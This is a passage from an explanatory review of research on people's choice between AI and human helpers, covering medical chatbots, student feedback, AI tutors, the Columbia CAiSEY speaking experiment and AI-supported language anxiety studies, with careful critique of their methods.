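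In two of the studies, participants then had a five-minute text conversation with either a human or an AI, assigned at random. Those who talked to a human found the person much less judgmental than they had expected, by about one standard deviation. Those who talked to the AI also found it less judgmental than expected, but by only half as much. This suggests that people overestimate how harshly others will judge them. If so, the rule may describe people's choices well even though those choices rest on a mistake. However, the human listeners had instructions to be supportive and empathetic, which a parent or a bank manager would not have. The researchers also excluded conversations in which either side sent fewer than three messages, which could have removed some that went badly.

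A single conversation changed which adviser people chose next. Among those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Chatbots are always available, so in daily life people are more likely to talk to one, which in turn makes them more likely to choose an AI again.

The choice between a human and an AI depends heavily on who the human is. In a fourth study, Shi and colleagues asked 981 people whom they would choose to discuss personal issues with, without specifying that the human was a stranger. At the start, 82.1% would choose a human and 25.4% an AI (participants could choose both). Many were probably thinking of a friend or a partner, who offers more support than a stranger but may also be able to embarrass them more.

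### A medical question on which the chatbot came last

In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) found that people were least willing to disclose sensitive information to a chatbot. This seems to go against the rule, since many medical problems are embarrassing. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that began with feeling cut off from friends and family and ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?"

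The script was the same for everyone. One group saw it as a phone chat with a doctor called Johnny Doe, another as a phone chat with an AI called MindGuideBot, and the rest imagined it happening face to face. Participants then rated how willing they would be to disclose private information and how disinhibited they felt, meaning how little they were held back by worries about judgment.

| Average rating | Face to face | Doctor by chat | Chatbot |
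|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to disclose | 4.78 | 4.23 | 3.85 |
| Disinhibition | 4.76 | 4.52 | 4.44 |
| "I think I had a chat with a machine-based agent" (1 to 7) | 3.10 | 5.12 | 5.92 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in willingness between the face-to-face and chatbot groups (p < 0.001), but it could well explain the differences in disinhibition (p = 0.197).

Alsaad and colleagues argue that distrust can cancel disinhibition. Patients may be relieved that a machine cannot think badly of them, but still hold back because they don't know where their data will go, because nobody is accountable for the advice, or because the sympathy seems fake. In the worked example, the person with the shopping habit gains $20 by choosing the AI, so they would choose the human instead if distrust lowered the AI's value to them by more than $20.

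But the results don't show that distrust cancelled out a feeling of relief. If it had, the chatbot group should have felt more disinhibited without being more willing to disclose, and it scored no higher on either measure. Distrust may have lowered both ratings, since they were very closely correlated (0.88). The researchers could not check this because they measured neither trust nor concern about privacy.

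Only the comparison between the doctor by chat and the chatbot isolates the effect of the machine, and the difference in willingness between those two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Many people in the doctor-by-chat group also thought they had been talking to a machine, which would make any difference harder to detect. The results show more clearly that people preferred talking in person to typing. They leave open whether the chatbot label itself made people hold back, so they do not overturn the opposite result from Lucas and colleagues, whose participants were actually interviewed.

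Alsaad and colleagues also did not let participants choose their listener. Shi and colleagues found that people rated an AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI, so an average over everyone can hide a minority who strongly prefer AI. Most people presumably do not hear voices and have little to confess when asked. A patient who hears voices and has avoided doctors for that reason might answer differently.

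To build trust, Alsaad and colleagues recommend that medical chatbots talk more like people, with natural pauses and phrases such as "I understand". The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* also recommends empathetic language and natural voices for healthcare and counselling. This advice could backfire with embarrassed patients, as humanlike features did with some students in Park and colleagues' hint experiment.

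### Paying for a listener

A trial at Peking University should give a more direct test. In *AI Neutrality, Social Image Concerns, and Uptake of Mental Health Support*, Du and Meng (2026) registered a plan to offer 600 people a ten-minute anonymous text conversation about a recent personal concern, with either another participant or an AI chatbot as the listener. Everyone receives some money and states the most they would pay for each kind of listener.

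The computer then picks one kind of listener and draws a random price. Participants buy the conversation if that price is no higher than the amount they stated, and they pay the drawn price, not the stated amount. It is therefore best for them to state what the conversation is really worth to them, since overstating it could mean paying too much and understating it could mean missing a conversation they would have been glad to buy. Those who don't buy do a paid reading task instead.

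Du and Meng divide the participants into three groups of 200:

- The control group gets no extra information.
- The neutrality group learns that the AI generates replies from statistical patterns and forms no subjective judgments.
- The evaluation group gets the same information, and also learns that the listener, human or AI, will write a short evaluation of them after the conversation.

The neutrality and evaluation groups are the useful ones to compare, because the AI is equally quick, skilled and private in both, apart from the written evaluation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neutrality group would pay 12 yuan for a human and 10 for the AI, while the evaluation group would pay 6 for a human and 9 for the AI. The first group would pay 2 yuan more for the human and the second 3 yuan more for the AI, a difference of 5 yuan in the AI's favour. Convenience cannot explain this difference,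 because it is the same in both groups, and neither can a general liking for people or machines.

If both prices fell equally, people would seem to dislike any written assessment, whoever wrote it. If neither fell, judgment would matter less than the other experiments suggest. Comparing the control and neutrality groups shows whether people value an AI more after reading that it does not judge.

Besides causing fear, the threat of an evaluation may make some participants curious to read a description of their own personality, and they might pay more for it. Others may be puzzled that an AI which supposedly forms no judgments is going to evaluate them. Du and Meng also measure concern about social image, expected judgment, empathy and privacy, which should help separate these reactions. Afterwards, participants get two weeks of free access to the AI and report in a follow-up survey how much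 they used it. Their answers will show whether people who paid to avoid a human listener keep using the AI once it is free.

Wei and Yao (2024), in *Social Class and Help-seeking Behavior from AI*, registered an experiment in which a supervisor and an AI are equally competent. Participants play junior consultants who face eight questions. For each one, they can work alone, ask the supervisor or ask the AI. They know that either source, if it helps, has an 80% chance of giving the right answer. They make all eight choices before seeing any answers, so they cannot base their choices on how well each source has done.

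In the main version, participants who want to ask the supervisor must go to another room to talk, which takes effort as well as courage. In a supplementary version, they send the supervisor a text message, as they would with an AI. If participants still avoided the supervisor in that version, the walk could not explain why. Du and Meng planned to finish in July 2026 and Wei and Yao in December 2025, but neither team has posted results in the registry.

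## University students who ask a chatbot before a teacher or classmate

University students choose several times a week whether to ask a person or an AI. Asking a person is often riskier for them than for participants in an experiment, because the lecturer who answers a question may also mark the exam. But a student can show an essay draft to ChatGPT on Sunday night and to a tutor on Thursday, so using a chatbot does not have to mean avoiding the tutor.

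### Feedback that students use but only half trust

In *Comparing Generative AI and teacher feedback*, Henderson, Bearman and colleagues (2025) report on a survey of students at four large Australian universities, carried out between August and October 2024. Of the 6,960 students asked whether they used generative AI for feedback on their work, 49.7% said they did. One of the researchers, de Mello Heredia, writes in *Uni students are using AI to ‘ask stupid questions’ and get feedback* that this feedback could be answers to questions, a list of an essay's strengths and weaknesses, or suggested edits.

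The share among all Australian students could be well below half. Student Voice AI's *Students use Generative AI for feedback, but trust teachers more* notes that everyone in the analysis already used AI for their studies. Only 5% of the students the universities invited took part, according to FE News' *AI or Teacher Feedback*. Those with strong views on AI may have been the most likely to reply.

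About 3,300 students who had used AI feedback compared it with their teachers' feedback.

| Rating | AI feedback | Teacher feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat or very helpful | 83.9% | 82.2% |
| Very helpful | 24.4% | 41.3% |
| Somewhat or very trustworthy | 60.1% | 90.5% |

So about two in five had asked for feedback from a source they would not call trustworthy. In the experiments on choosing an adviser, people who picked the AI gave up the human's competence, but a student who can ask both doesn't have to. Even a doubtful comment on a paragraph may be worth having if it takes ten seconds to get.

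The students also wrote 8,642 usable comments. They liked that AI feedback was quick, plentiful, and easy to get and understand, and they saw it as less risky than going to a teacher. One was glad "to ask stupid questions that I'm too ashamed to ask my teacher". De Mello Heredia adds that students could ask repeatedly without feeling like a burden. One student in the two-label tutoring experiment also worried about being a burden.

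It is harder to say how common each reason was. FE News reports that 99.3% said AI feedback was easier to get than a teacher's, and that 91.3% said it did not make them feel bad. These are probably percentages of the comments that touched on each subject. If ten students mention feeling bad and nine of them say AI feedback doesn't make them feel that way, the figure is 90%, even if thousands of others never mentioned it. The comments show that some students use AI to avoid embarrassment, but not whether it is one student in three or one in thirty.

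Among the half of students who did not use AI for feedback, 28.7% didn't trust it, 28.1% didn't know it could give feedback and 23% objected to it on principle. Only 6% said that they valued human connection, and 2.7% mentioned privacy. The 28.1% presumably includes some students who dread showing a draft to their teacher and don't know they could show it to a chatbot instead.

Gentler feedback may also be less useful. Students found AI feedback less negative in tone than their teachers', but one called teacher feedback "more challenging but rewarding" and was sceptical of AI because it seemed to confirm what they already thought. Buckingham Shum and Girdler (2025), in *GenAI vs teachers*, note that teachers were better at identifying what really needed to improve. They also caution that very few of these students would have tried a chatbot that worked from their own course materials.

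### An AI tutor and the teaching assistants

In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026) followed 309 of the 720 students enrolled in a cybersecurity course at an American public university in spring 2025. The students could use both an AI tutor and human teaching assistants for the same exercises. They learned by solving practical challenges, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable web server, which made up 80% of the grade.

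The tutor was a chat window beside the exercise. It had access to the student's latest saved file and the commands they had typed, so a student who was stuck did not have to describe the problem. The researchers instructed it to guide students with questions and did not give it the solutions. Half the students sent it at least 353 messages over the term.

The students used the tutor heavily, but not because they thought it was better than a person. Of those who compared it with the teaching assistants, 138 of 226 rated it worse at clearing up confusion, 136 of 234 at explaining concepts, and 113 of 224 at finding bugs. The tutor ran on GPT-4o, which far stronger models have since replaced, so a similar course might get different ratings today.

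When students compared the two in their own words, 25 named availability as the tutor's advantage and 8 named lower social barriers. One said being able to use it at any time was "the most dominant advantage", and another said they had not felt judged by it. I would not use these counts to measure how much each advantage matters, since most of the 293 students surveyed mentioned neither.

 There are also reasons to think that the count understates fear of judgment:

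- Admitting to embarrassment is itself embarrassing, and the researchers linked each student's answers to their chats and course results.
- Students had to let the researchers collect their chats before they could use the tutor, which may have kept away those who most disliked the idea of someone reading their questions.
- Students who had never asked a teaching assistant for a given kind of help could skip that comparison. For clearing up confusion, 67 of the 293 gave no rating, and anyone too nervous to approach an assistant would be among them.

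Students' behavior later in the term suggests that availability and freedom from judgment were not enough by themselves. The tutor still offered both in the last module, yet 168 students stopped using it or cut back. The most common reason, which 77 of them gave, was that it was bad at the harder challenges. One moved to the course's Discord group chat and found it "much more useful and constructive", although other people could read the questions there. Another switched to a stronger version of ChatGPT.

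The messages show how little students worried about the tutor's opinion of them. One student typed "next?", another told it "you are useless", and a third begged for the "correct commands pleaseee". Few people would write that way to a human teaching assistant. Still, only 3.5% of messages asked for the full solution, the clearest form of executive help-seeking. The tutor usually refused such requests, so students may have learned not to make them.

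### Why convenience can hide embarrassment

In other studies of computing students, convenience was also the main reason for using a chatbot. In *Understanding Programming Students' Help-Seeking Preferences in the Era of Generative AI* (Penney, Acharya and colleagues, 2025), 20 novices studied a programming topic, half with ChatGPT and half with a human tutor over Discord. The students liked ChatGPT's speed and convenience but did not trust it to be accurate. They generally preferred instructors and tutors for learning something entirely new, and ChatGPT for common topics or when little was at stake.

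Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues (2025), in *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?*, surveyed 410 computing students at 23 Dutch high schools, vocational colleges and universities in spring 2025. At all three types of school, most students said they used AI because it made things easier or faster. Far fewer said it helped them feel confident (19.3% in high schools, 30.7% in vocational colleges and 29.2% in universities). Confidence is only loosely related to fear of judgment, since a student can gain confidence by getting the code to work.

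Together, these answers suggest that availability accounts for most everyday use and that relief from judgment matters to a minority. But the two reasons are connected in practice. The student with the endless loop, who opens a chatbot at midnight because nobody else is awake, would truthfully tell a researcher that they used it because it was available. Yet the student may be stuck at midnight because fear of judgment led them to put off emailing the lecturer all week.

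Students probably often delay asking for help. Gray and Hobbs asked their students how they usually sought help before introducing them to Beacon, the course chatbot. The students generally felt comfortable asking lecturers, but 62.5% sometimes avoided asking even when they needed help, and nearly nine in ten preferred to try a problem alone first. The group was tiny, and some of these students may have enjoyed working things out.

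### Questions that no longer reach classmates

A chatbot can replace a classmate as easily as a teacher. In an earlier study by Irene Hou and others, published in 2024, North American computing students still ranked online search, friends and teachers above AI for learning about concepts. But some already liked AI because they did not want to burden others or look foolish.

Hou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. Thirteen said that asking other students for help now often involved AI, whether or not they used it themselves. One student who had never used it asked friends for a push in the right direction and got code that ChatGPT had written. Another student said she would put a friend's question to ChatGPT and pass on the answer, and the friend would thank her for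 helping so much.

Eleven of the 17 had noticed effects on their student community, such as greater isolation. Their accounts suggest several ways students can lose connections with classmates.

When students ask a chatbot first, fewer questions appear where others can see them. If a student posts a question about loops in a class group chat, one classmate answers it and twenty others may read the exchange, including some who were too shy to ask. If the student asks ChatGPT instead, no classmates see the answer. They then have less reason to read the chat, so fewer people are around to answer the next question. One student said that her new classes still had a Discord server but that hardly anyone talked there. Another had stopped browsing such forums after starting to use ChatGPT more.

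Classmates and others whom students ask for help can also turn them away by sending them to a chatbot. One student said that anyone who admits to struggling will probably hear "just ChatGPT that instead". Hou and colleagues suggest that students who get this reply may be more reluctant to ask again. They risked admitting a difficulty and got no more help than a chatbot would have given them privately.

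Students who stop asking other people for help also miss things they would not have known to ask about. Several interviewees valued other students for career tips and enthusiasm, and one said that talking to people can teach you things you had not set out to learn. A fourth-year on the board of an honour society saw less contact between beginners and experienced students. Beginners often get to know older students by asking them for help, so a beginner who gets a good answer from a chatbot can still miss the chance to find a mentor.

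It is less clear whether asking a classmate becomes more embarrassing as fewer people do it. In the model behind the Indian village experiment, a question in a silent group is strong evidence that the asker is struggling. By that logic, a quiet class chat should discourage students from posting. But one interviewee said he and his friends now mostly don't ask each other about problems ChatGPT can solve. If everyone did this, only hard problems would reach the group, and a question would suggest the asker had already tried the obvious things. Asking might then become less embarrassing, at least for students who use a chatbot first.

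The interviews are weak evidence of how widespread these changes are. Hou and colleagues call the changes anecdotal and say nobody has yet confirmed them with other data. They recruited partly through student organisations and Discord servers, where people who care about such communities are easy to find. Class servers were especially useful when universities taught online during the pandemic, so some may have gone quiet because students returned to campus.

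The Dutch survey is more reassuring. Alpizar-Chacon and colleagues asked students to rank the places they went for help in a particular course. On average, college and university students put online search first, and high school students put friends and classmates first. AI ranked behind search and friends. Its position among university students had barely changed since a similar survey a year earlier, which suggests its rise had levelled off. The researchers saw no clear evidence that students had stopped learning from one another.

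Both studies could be right. A ranking shows the order in which students prefer their sources but doesn't measure how often they use each one. A student who used to ask friends ten times a month and now asks four times may still rank friends above AI. Alpizar-Chacon and colleagues also suggest that North American students may face more competition or have had more exposure to AI. Counts of class forum messages from before and after 2022 would be better evidence than either study, especially if they separated simple questions from hard ones.

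### The students who hold back most

A chatbot can matter more to some students than averages show. In *Chatbots Mitigate Help-Seeking Avoidance*, Gaskin, Blondeel and colleagues (2024) introduced chatbots as anonymous teaching assistants in an introductory information systems course. They were interested in introverted students and those from under-represented groups, who may avoid asking for help because they worry about how they come across. Students from under-represented groups may also face stereotype threat, the fear of confirming a low opinion that others hold of their group, so asking a basic question can seem to risk the group's reputation as well as their own.

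Gaskin and colleagues report that the chatbots made these students significantly more willing to seek help. Fear of judgment could explain this, but the chatbots also answered in real time, which would make anyone more willing to ask. If introverted students gained more than outgoing ones from the same chatbot, fear of judgment would be the better explanation, because both groups get answers equally fast.

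Gray and Hobbs cite research by Broadbent and Howe in which confident students were more likely to seek help but gained the least from it. Among unconfident students, seeking help was associated with academic success. Chatbots could therefore be of great benefit if they get unconfident students to ask for help at all, since these students seem to benefit most from it.

However, some of the same students may lose the most if peer networks shrink. Hou and colleagues point to the unwritten rules of university life, such as how to approach a professor or find an internship. Students whose parents went to university can learn these at home, but first-generation students depend more on classmates and mentors. A chatbot will not mention an internship to a student who only asks about loops. Hou and colleagues did not measure this loss, and neither they nor Gaskin and colleagues compared it with the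 benefit of asking privately.

### Beacon, a chatbot for students who hesitate

Gray and Hobbs built Beacon for students who are reluctant to approach a lecturer. They wanted it to be private and immediate, with a supportive tone and a familiar chat window, and they hoped it would be a first step towards asking staff. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which software looks up relevant text and a language model then writes an answer from it. In Beacon, this works as follows:

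1. Teaching staff choose the material, such as slides, lab exercises and assessment guidance. The software cuts it into short passages and labels each with its source.
2. A second model turns each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists.
3. The software converts the student's question in the same way and finds the seven passages whose lists are closest to it. If the student follows up with "Can you explain more?", the software first rewrites the message to include the topic, since those words alone could refer to anything.
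4. The language model gets the question, the conversation so far and the seven passages, with instructions to answer only from the passages. The student sees the sources next to the answer and can check them.

The software always picks seven passages, even if none fits the question well. The instructions tell the model not to speculate in that case, but several students still reported mistakes or confusing answers, particularly on subjects the course material barely covered. One found Beacon "slightly useless" for anything out of scope.

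Beacon is meant to give explanations and pseudocode (a plain-language outline of a program) and leave the finished code to the student. This is because Gray and Hobbs want students to learn to solve problems themselves, and because they had seen a sharp rise in misconduct cases involving AI. A student who copies code from ChatGPT may hand in techniques the course never taught, which makes the marker suspicious. Beacon should make this less likely because it keeps to the course material. One student complained that ordinary chatbots rush to the full answer, and said that Beacon "forces me to consider facts, but work out the answer myself".

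Of the 15 students who tried the chatbot, 13 (86.7%) agreed that it made it easier to get help privately, but only 8 (53.3%) agreed that it made them less anxious. At least 5 therefore found private help easier to get but did not report feeling less anxious. This fits the idea that privacy relieves students' worry about what others think but not their own sense of failure.

Only seven of the fifteen students said they would use Beacon again for their course, and six would recommend it. So at least six who found private help easier did not say they would use it again. Many had complained about slow, overlong answers, and the ease of asking in private evidently did not make up for them. Fourteen thought Beacon could particularly help students with low confidence, though they were guessing about other people.

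Gray and Hobbs had no comparison group, so they cannot tell how much of the relief was due to Beacon. Students might have felt just as relieved using ChatGPT or a search box for the lecture slides, or become less anxious by working through the exercises. Some may have overstated their relief out of politeness, since Beacon's makers were giving them a £10 voucher. Even without these problems, the sample was only fifteen people, so the share of similar students who would feel less anxious could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 79%.

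The trial also could not show whether Beacon leads hesitant students to ask for help, because the researchers gave everyone six tasks to complete with it. Students therefore never had to decide to ask, which is the hardest step for those who hesitate. A better trial would give half the students in a large course Beacon for a term and the other half a search box for the same material, then count how many in each half asked a lecturer or classmate for help. If Beacon is a first step towards asking people, as its designers hope, more of its users should do so. If fewer do, Beacon is replacing the conversations it was supposed to encourage.

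## Practising with an AI before speaking in class: the Columbia experiment

Gray and Hobbs could not show whether a private chatbot leads students to ask people for help. Researchers at Columbia Business School came closer by counting how often students spoke up in class after practising alone with an AI. In *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that after using the AI twice, students made about 31% more voluntary contributions in each later session. If so, private practice encourages students to engage with people rather than avoid them, but the evidence for this is weaker than the 31% figure suggests.

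A required strategy course in autumn 2025 had 759 first-year MBA students in ten sections of 72 to 77. They read a business case before each class and then discussed it with the lecturer. The researchers randomly gave each student access to CAiSEY, a voice-based AI discussion partner, for two of the ten case discussions. For one case, the question was whether a publicly owned firm must consider sustainability while pursuing its financial goals. The student picked a side and defended it aloud, and CAiSEY challenged the argument from the other side. They took turns until the student ended the conversation. The student then wrote a short reflection and got automatic feedback.

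Teaching assistants who did not know which students had the tool noted every time somebody spoke in class. They also noted "cold calls", when the lecturer picked a student whose hand was down. Excluding these, each student made an average of 0.73 voluntary contributions per session. A contribution could be an opinion or an answer as well as a question, so not all of them were requests for help. But speaking up carries a similar risk to asking for help, because the student may look ignorant in front of seventy people.

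### Chance decided when, not whether

Every student got the tool twice, but at different times, so the researchers could compare students who had already used it with those who had not. Suppose Ana practises before sessions 3 and 5, and Ben before sessions 9 and 11. In sessions 6 to 8, Ana has practised twice and Ben not at all, so Ben's behaviour shows roughly what Ana would have done without the tool. Ana may be more talkative than Ben, so the researchers measured each student against their own average. Session 7 may cover a case that everyone enjoys arguing about, so they compared students only with others in the same session of the same section. Chance alone decided who practised earlier, so any remaining difference should come from the practice or from luck.

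This design allows a comparison between students who have used CAiSEY and those who have not used it yet, but not between a term with the tool and a term without it. By the last few sessions, almost every student has practised with it.

Many students also used the tool only briefly. In each session, 92% to 99% of those with access held at least one conversation, but only 38% to 67% talked for ten minutes or more, the researchers' threshold for proper use. Comparing long talkers with short talkers would be misleading, because keen students probably talk longer to CAiSEY and also speak more in class. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate two effects. The first is the effect of being assigned access, averaged over everyone who got it, however they used it. The second is the effect of a ten-minute conversation, which they calculate by scaling up the first. For example, if assignment adds an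 average of 0.1 contributions per session and causes only half the students to hold a long conversation, then each long conversation adds 0.2, assuming that shorter conversations add nothing.

The estimated effect depends heavily on how long a conversation must be to count. After their second assignment, students spoke 0.112 more times in each later session, or 15% of the average. The estimate for a ten-minute conversation is 0.227, or 31%. When the researchers counted any conversation of at least four minutes, which about nine in ten students with access held, the estimate was 0.122, or 17%. The 31% figure is right only if a nine-minute debate has no effect, which is hard to believe. A lecturer deciding whether to assign such a tool can more reasonably expect an increase nearer 15%.

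### What two uses added up to

The 31% is also only the gain that the second use added to the gain from the first. The table gives the estimates for conversations of ten minutes or more, in voluntary contributions per session.

| When | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same session, first use | −0.040 | −0.18 to 0.10 |
| Same session, second use | −0.036 | −0.16 to 0.09 |
| Next session, first use | −0.151 | −0.28 to −0.02 |
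| Next session, second use | 0.183 | 0.01 to 0.35 |
| All later sessions, first use | −0.059 | −0.23 to 0.11 |
| All later sessions, extra effect of second use | 0.227 | 0.04 to 0.42 |
| All later sessions, both uses together | 0.168 | −0.11 to 0.44 |

The last row compares students who have practised twice with students who have never practised. The best estimate is that those who have practised twice speak about 23% more, but the data are compatible with anything from 15% less to 61% more. Some of the apparent benefit of the second use may just be recovery from a dip after the first. The dip may have occurred because students were more cautious in the next class after CAiSEY had criticised their arguments. Both the dip and the later gain could also be due to chance, because the researchers ran many tests without adjusting for the number of them.

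First assignments also mostly came early in the course, and second assignments late. About two thirds of first assignments were in sessions 2 to 5, and more than three quarters of second assignments were in session 8 or later. Practice might work better once students know the course and each other, in which case using the AI once, late in the course, would help as much as using it twice.

The positive effect of the second use stays statistically significant at every threshold from four to ten minutes, and it barely changes (0.213) when the analysis excludes a section with faulty attendance records. However, the main analysis covers only 504 of the 759 students, because two sections did not record cold calls separately and the researchers left out students they could not observe in both of their assigned sessions.

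Dan Wang, the lead author, has an interest in the result because he founded CAiSEY, according to Martin (2026) in *AICoP*. Columbia Business School reports that CAiSEY has 3,000 student users in ten business schools. The paper declares no competing interests. The teaching assistants did not know who had used CAiSEY, so they could not have favoured it in their counts, but a repeat of the experiment by outsiders would be useful.

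### Better prepared or less afraid?

Wang and colleagues suggest two ways practice might help by reducing fear of negative evaluation. Students who know the material better have less reason to expect to say something foolish. Students who have rehearsed aloud may also find speaking less frightening, however well they know the case. The researchers did not measure this fear, so they could not test either explanation directly.

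The first route does not easily explain the timing of the effect. Students who have just spent ten minutes arguing about a case should know it best in that day's class, yet they spoke no more than usual in the sessions they had practised for. They contributed more only in later discussions, which they had all prepared for without CAiSEY. The practice must therefore have had a more general effect, such as making students used to defending a position or more at ease doing so. But greater ease should also have helped on the day of the second practice, and it did not.

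Students rated their experience on a seven-point scale in surveys at midterm and at the end of term, and 627 completed both. Each long conversation in the second half of the course was associated with a rise of 0.13 points in comfort with speaking up and 0.12 points in perceived learning. Both increases are small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Focus and motivation did not change detectably.

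However, these estimates assume that ratings would have stayed level without CAiSEY. That is doubtful for perceived learning, because students on a strategy course should feel they have learned more by the end. The researchers' model implies that perceived learning rose by about 0.16 points among students who had both assignments before midterm and by about 0.15 among those who had both after it. If CAiSEY had caused the rise, the second group should have gained more.

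The implied rises in comfort are 0.04 and 0.15. The gap is in the expected direction, but the paper does not test whether it is larger than chance would produce. Average comfort at the end of term (5.67) was also no higher than in a poll before the course (about 5.74). The poll may have been worded differently, but students may also have been regaining confidence they had lost in the first weeks. The surveys therefore give slight evidence that practice made speaking less frightening, and almost none that it improved students' command of the material. The experiment measured participation and students' own sense of having learned, whereas trials in schools have measured test scores.

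Looking at who benefited would be a better way to separate the two routes. If practice works by calming people, students who dreaded speaking should have gained the most. Wang and colleagues could have checked this, since they asked about comfort before the course, but they report no results for different kinds of student. Most of these MBA students were already fairly comfortable speaking, so the experiment provides little evidence about students who never volunteer to speak.

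The experiment also doesn't show whether the partner had to be an AI, because students without access prepared in their usual way rather than by debating with a classmate. In a trial by Ghosh and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues describe, students who used a self-guided digital tool without generative AI also reported less fear of negative evaluation. Speaking aloud may matter too. Columbia Business School notes that speaking to an AI can feel "higher stakes" than typing to one, which makes it closer to speaking in class. When CAiSEY offered both voice and typing in an earlier elective course, students typed in 52% of their 957 conversations, according to *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026). The later experiment had no typed version, so its results may not apply to students' typed chats with ordinary chatbots.

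### Anxiety about speaking a foreign language

Language classes are a better place to look for an effect of anxiety, because a learner may know what to say and still worry that classmates will laugh at how they say it.

In 2023, Tai and Chen had 112 eighth-grade learners of English do activities with Google Assistant, a voice assistant, for two weeks. By the end, the pupils were more willing to speak English and less anxious about it. Tai and Chen compared the same pupils before and after, so some of the change may have come from getting used to the questionnaire or from two weeks of extra practice of any kind.

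*Comparing the effects of intelligent personal assistant-human and human-human interactions* (Tai, 2024) added human partners. For 12 weeks, 92 first-year college students practised out of class in ten-minute sessions twice a week with a voice assistant, a native English speaker or a non-native speaker. The assistant group ended up the most willing to communicate. They praised the assistant's patience and the convenience of practising anywhere, at any time and at their own pace, so the effects of relief from judgment and ease of access can't be separated in this result. The result is also based on what students said they were willing to do.

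More recent studies have measured both anxiety and speaking ability, so they can show whether the two change together. Jia, Chen and Wang (2026), in *AI-Mediated Informal Digital Learning of English for Speaking Development*, followed 89 Chinese university students for 12 weeks. One group talked to ChatGPT by voice for 15 minutes twice a week, and the other did pair discussions and role-plays for about as long. Ten weeks after the practice ended, the ChatGPT group averaged 15.3 out of 20 in a speaking exam, against 11.5 for the other group. The ChatGPT students were also less anxious, averaging 46.6 against 58.5 on a scale from 18 to 90.

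These differences are very large for six hours of practice, which calls for caution. Right after the practice ended, the gap in speaking was 2.2 standard deviations, which would put the average ChatGPT student above almost 99% of the other group. The researchers did not randomly assign individual students, so the groups may have differed in ways that the tests beforehand missed. The ChatGPT group spoke better and worried less, but the study did not test whether one caused the other.

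Mousazadeh (2026), in *Generative AI and Oral Proficiency*, did run such a test, with 380 learners in Iran. For eight weeks they did the same speaking tasks three times a week, either with ChatGPT or with another learner. The ChatGPT group gained clearly more on a 20-point speaking test. The abstract gives gains of 2.90 points for the ChatGPT group and 0.75 for the other group, but the results section gives 2.35 and 0.50.

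Mousazadeh then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a benefit comes through an intermediate change. If ChatGPT helped by calming people, its users should have become calmer, and those who calmed down most should have improved most. The analysis multiplies the strengths of these two links to get an indirect effect. For anxiety this was 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.20), so it could well be zero. For motivation to learn the language it was 0.28 (0.20 to 0.36), about 18% of ChatGPT's total advantage. Even the top of the interval for anxiety would be only about 13% of that total.

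In the most direct test available, reduced anxiety explained little or none of the gain. This result is not conclusive, since Mousazadeh did not randomise the learners either, and some may have become more motivated because they noticed their English improving. But a simpler explanation for most of the advantage is that ChatGPT corrected errors at once, for instance by suggesting "he goes" for "he go", while a fellow learner at the same modest level might not have noticed them.

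A study in Turkey also suggests that feeling calmer doesn't necessarily mean speaking better. In *Reducing anxiety and enhancing performance* (Susoy, 2026), 48 students took one speaking exam with a chatbot and a similar one with human examiners, and half took the chatbot exam first. They were slightly less anxious before the chatbot exam (98.5 against 102.9 on a scale from 33 to 165), but scored about the same on both (9.2 against 9.4 out of 12). In interviews with 11 of the students, a common complaint was that the AI itself made them anxious because it was strict and unfamiliar. They often described the human examiners as empathetic. The students had never used a chatbot for language learning before, so practice might have made it less stressful.

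Reviews of the wider literature find that anxiety usually falls, but they cannot establish why. *Can generative AI really improve language learning?*, a summary of 51 studies, reports large improvements in language skills and in feelings such as confidence and anxiety. Wang, Cui and Pan (2026), in *Research on the impact of artificial intelligence*, reviewed 21 studies, of which 13 found that speaking anxiety fell and 2 that it rose slightly. They propose a direct route, in which learners relax because nobody judges them, and an indirect one, in which learners speak better and therefore worry less. The indirect route reverses the usual explanation, that learners speak better because they are calmer. Jia and colleagues' results are consistent with both routes. One study in the review, of the chatbot Replika, found that learners' speaking improved but their anxiety did not fall.

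### From the machine back to people

For a nervous learner, an AI partner is useful mainly if the practice helps them speak with people. Jia and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. After practising with an AI, the students did better in a face-to-face exam that included a discussion with classmates.

In *AI-Assisted Speaking Practice and Human-Directed Communicative Readiness*, Wang and Li (2026) asked 708 English learners how much they had spoken to AI in the past four weeks and how willing they were to speak to teachers, classmates and people they knew less well. Those who practised more were more willing (a standardised coefficient of 0.38), and lower anxiety statistically accounted for about a third of the link. The survey was conducted at a single point in time, so calmer, more willing speakers may simply practise more. Wang and Li say they have not shown that the practice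 carries over to real conversations.

In the second study, 726 people imagined preparing for a discussion in English, either with an AI voice assistant or by recording themselves on a phone. They expected to feel less anxious after using the assistant. A phone recording has no human listener either, so freedom from judgment cannot explain the difference. The assistant adds conversation and feedback, which a patient human partner could also provide.

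People also expected to be more anxious if they would be formally evaluated in the discussion. Wang, Cui and Pan report that in one of the two studies where speaking anxiety rose, after practising with AI, learners worried more about what their teachers and classmates would think of them.

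## Test scores when help is always available: the Turkish school experiment and later trials

If fear of judgment keeps students from asking for help, a chatbot should lead them to ask more questions. Whether they learn more depends on what they ask for and how they use the answers. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a Turkish high school in which some pupils practised mathematics with a chatbot, then took an exam without it. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils without one, but 17% lower on the exam.

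### Better practice, worse exams

The experiment, published in the journal PNAS in 2025, involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each one, a teacher went over a topic such as combinatorics, and pupils worked through practice problems and then sat a closed-book exam in which every question resembled one of those problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

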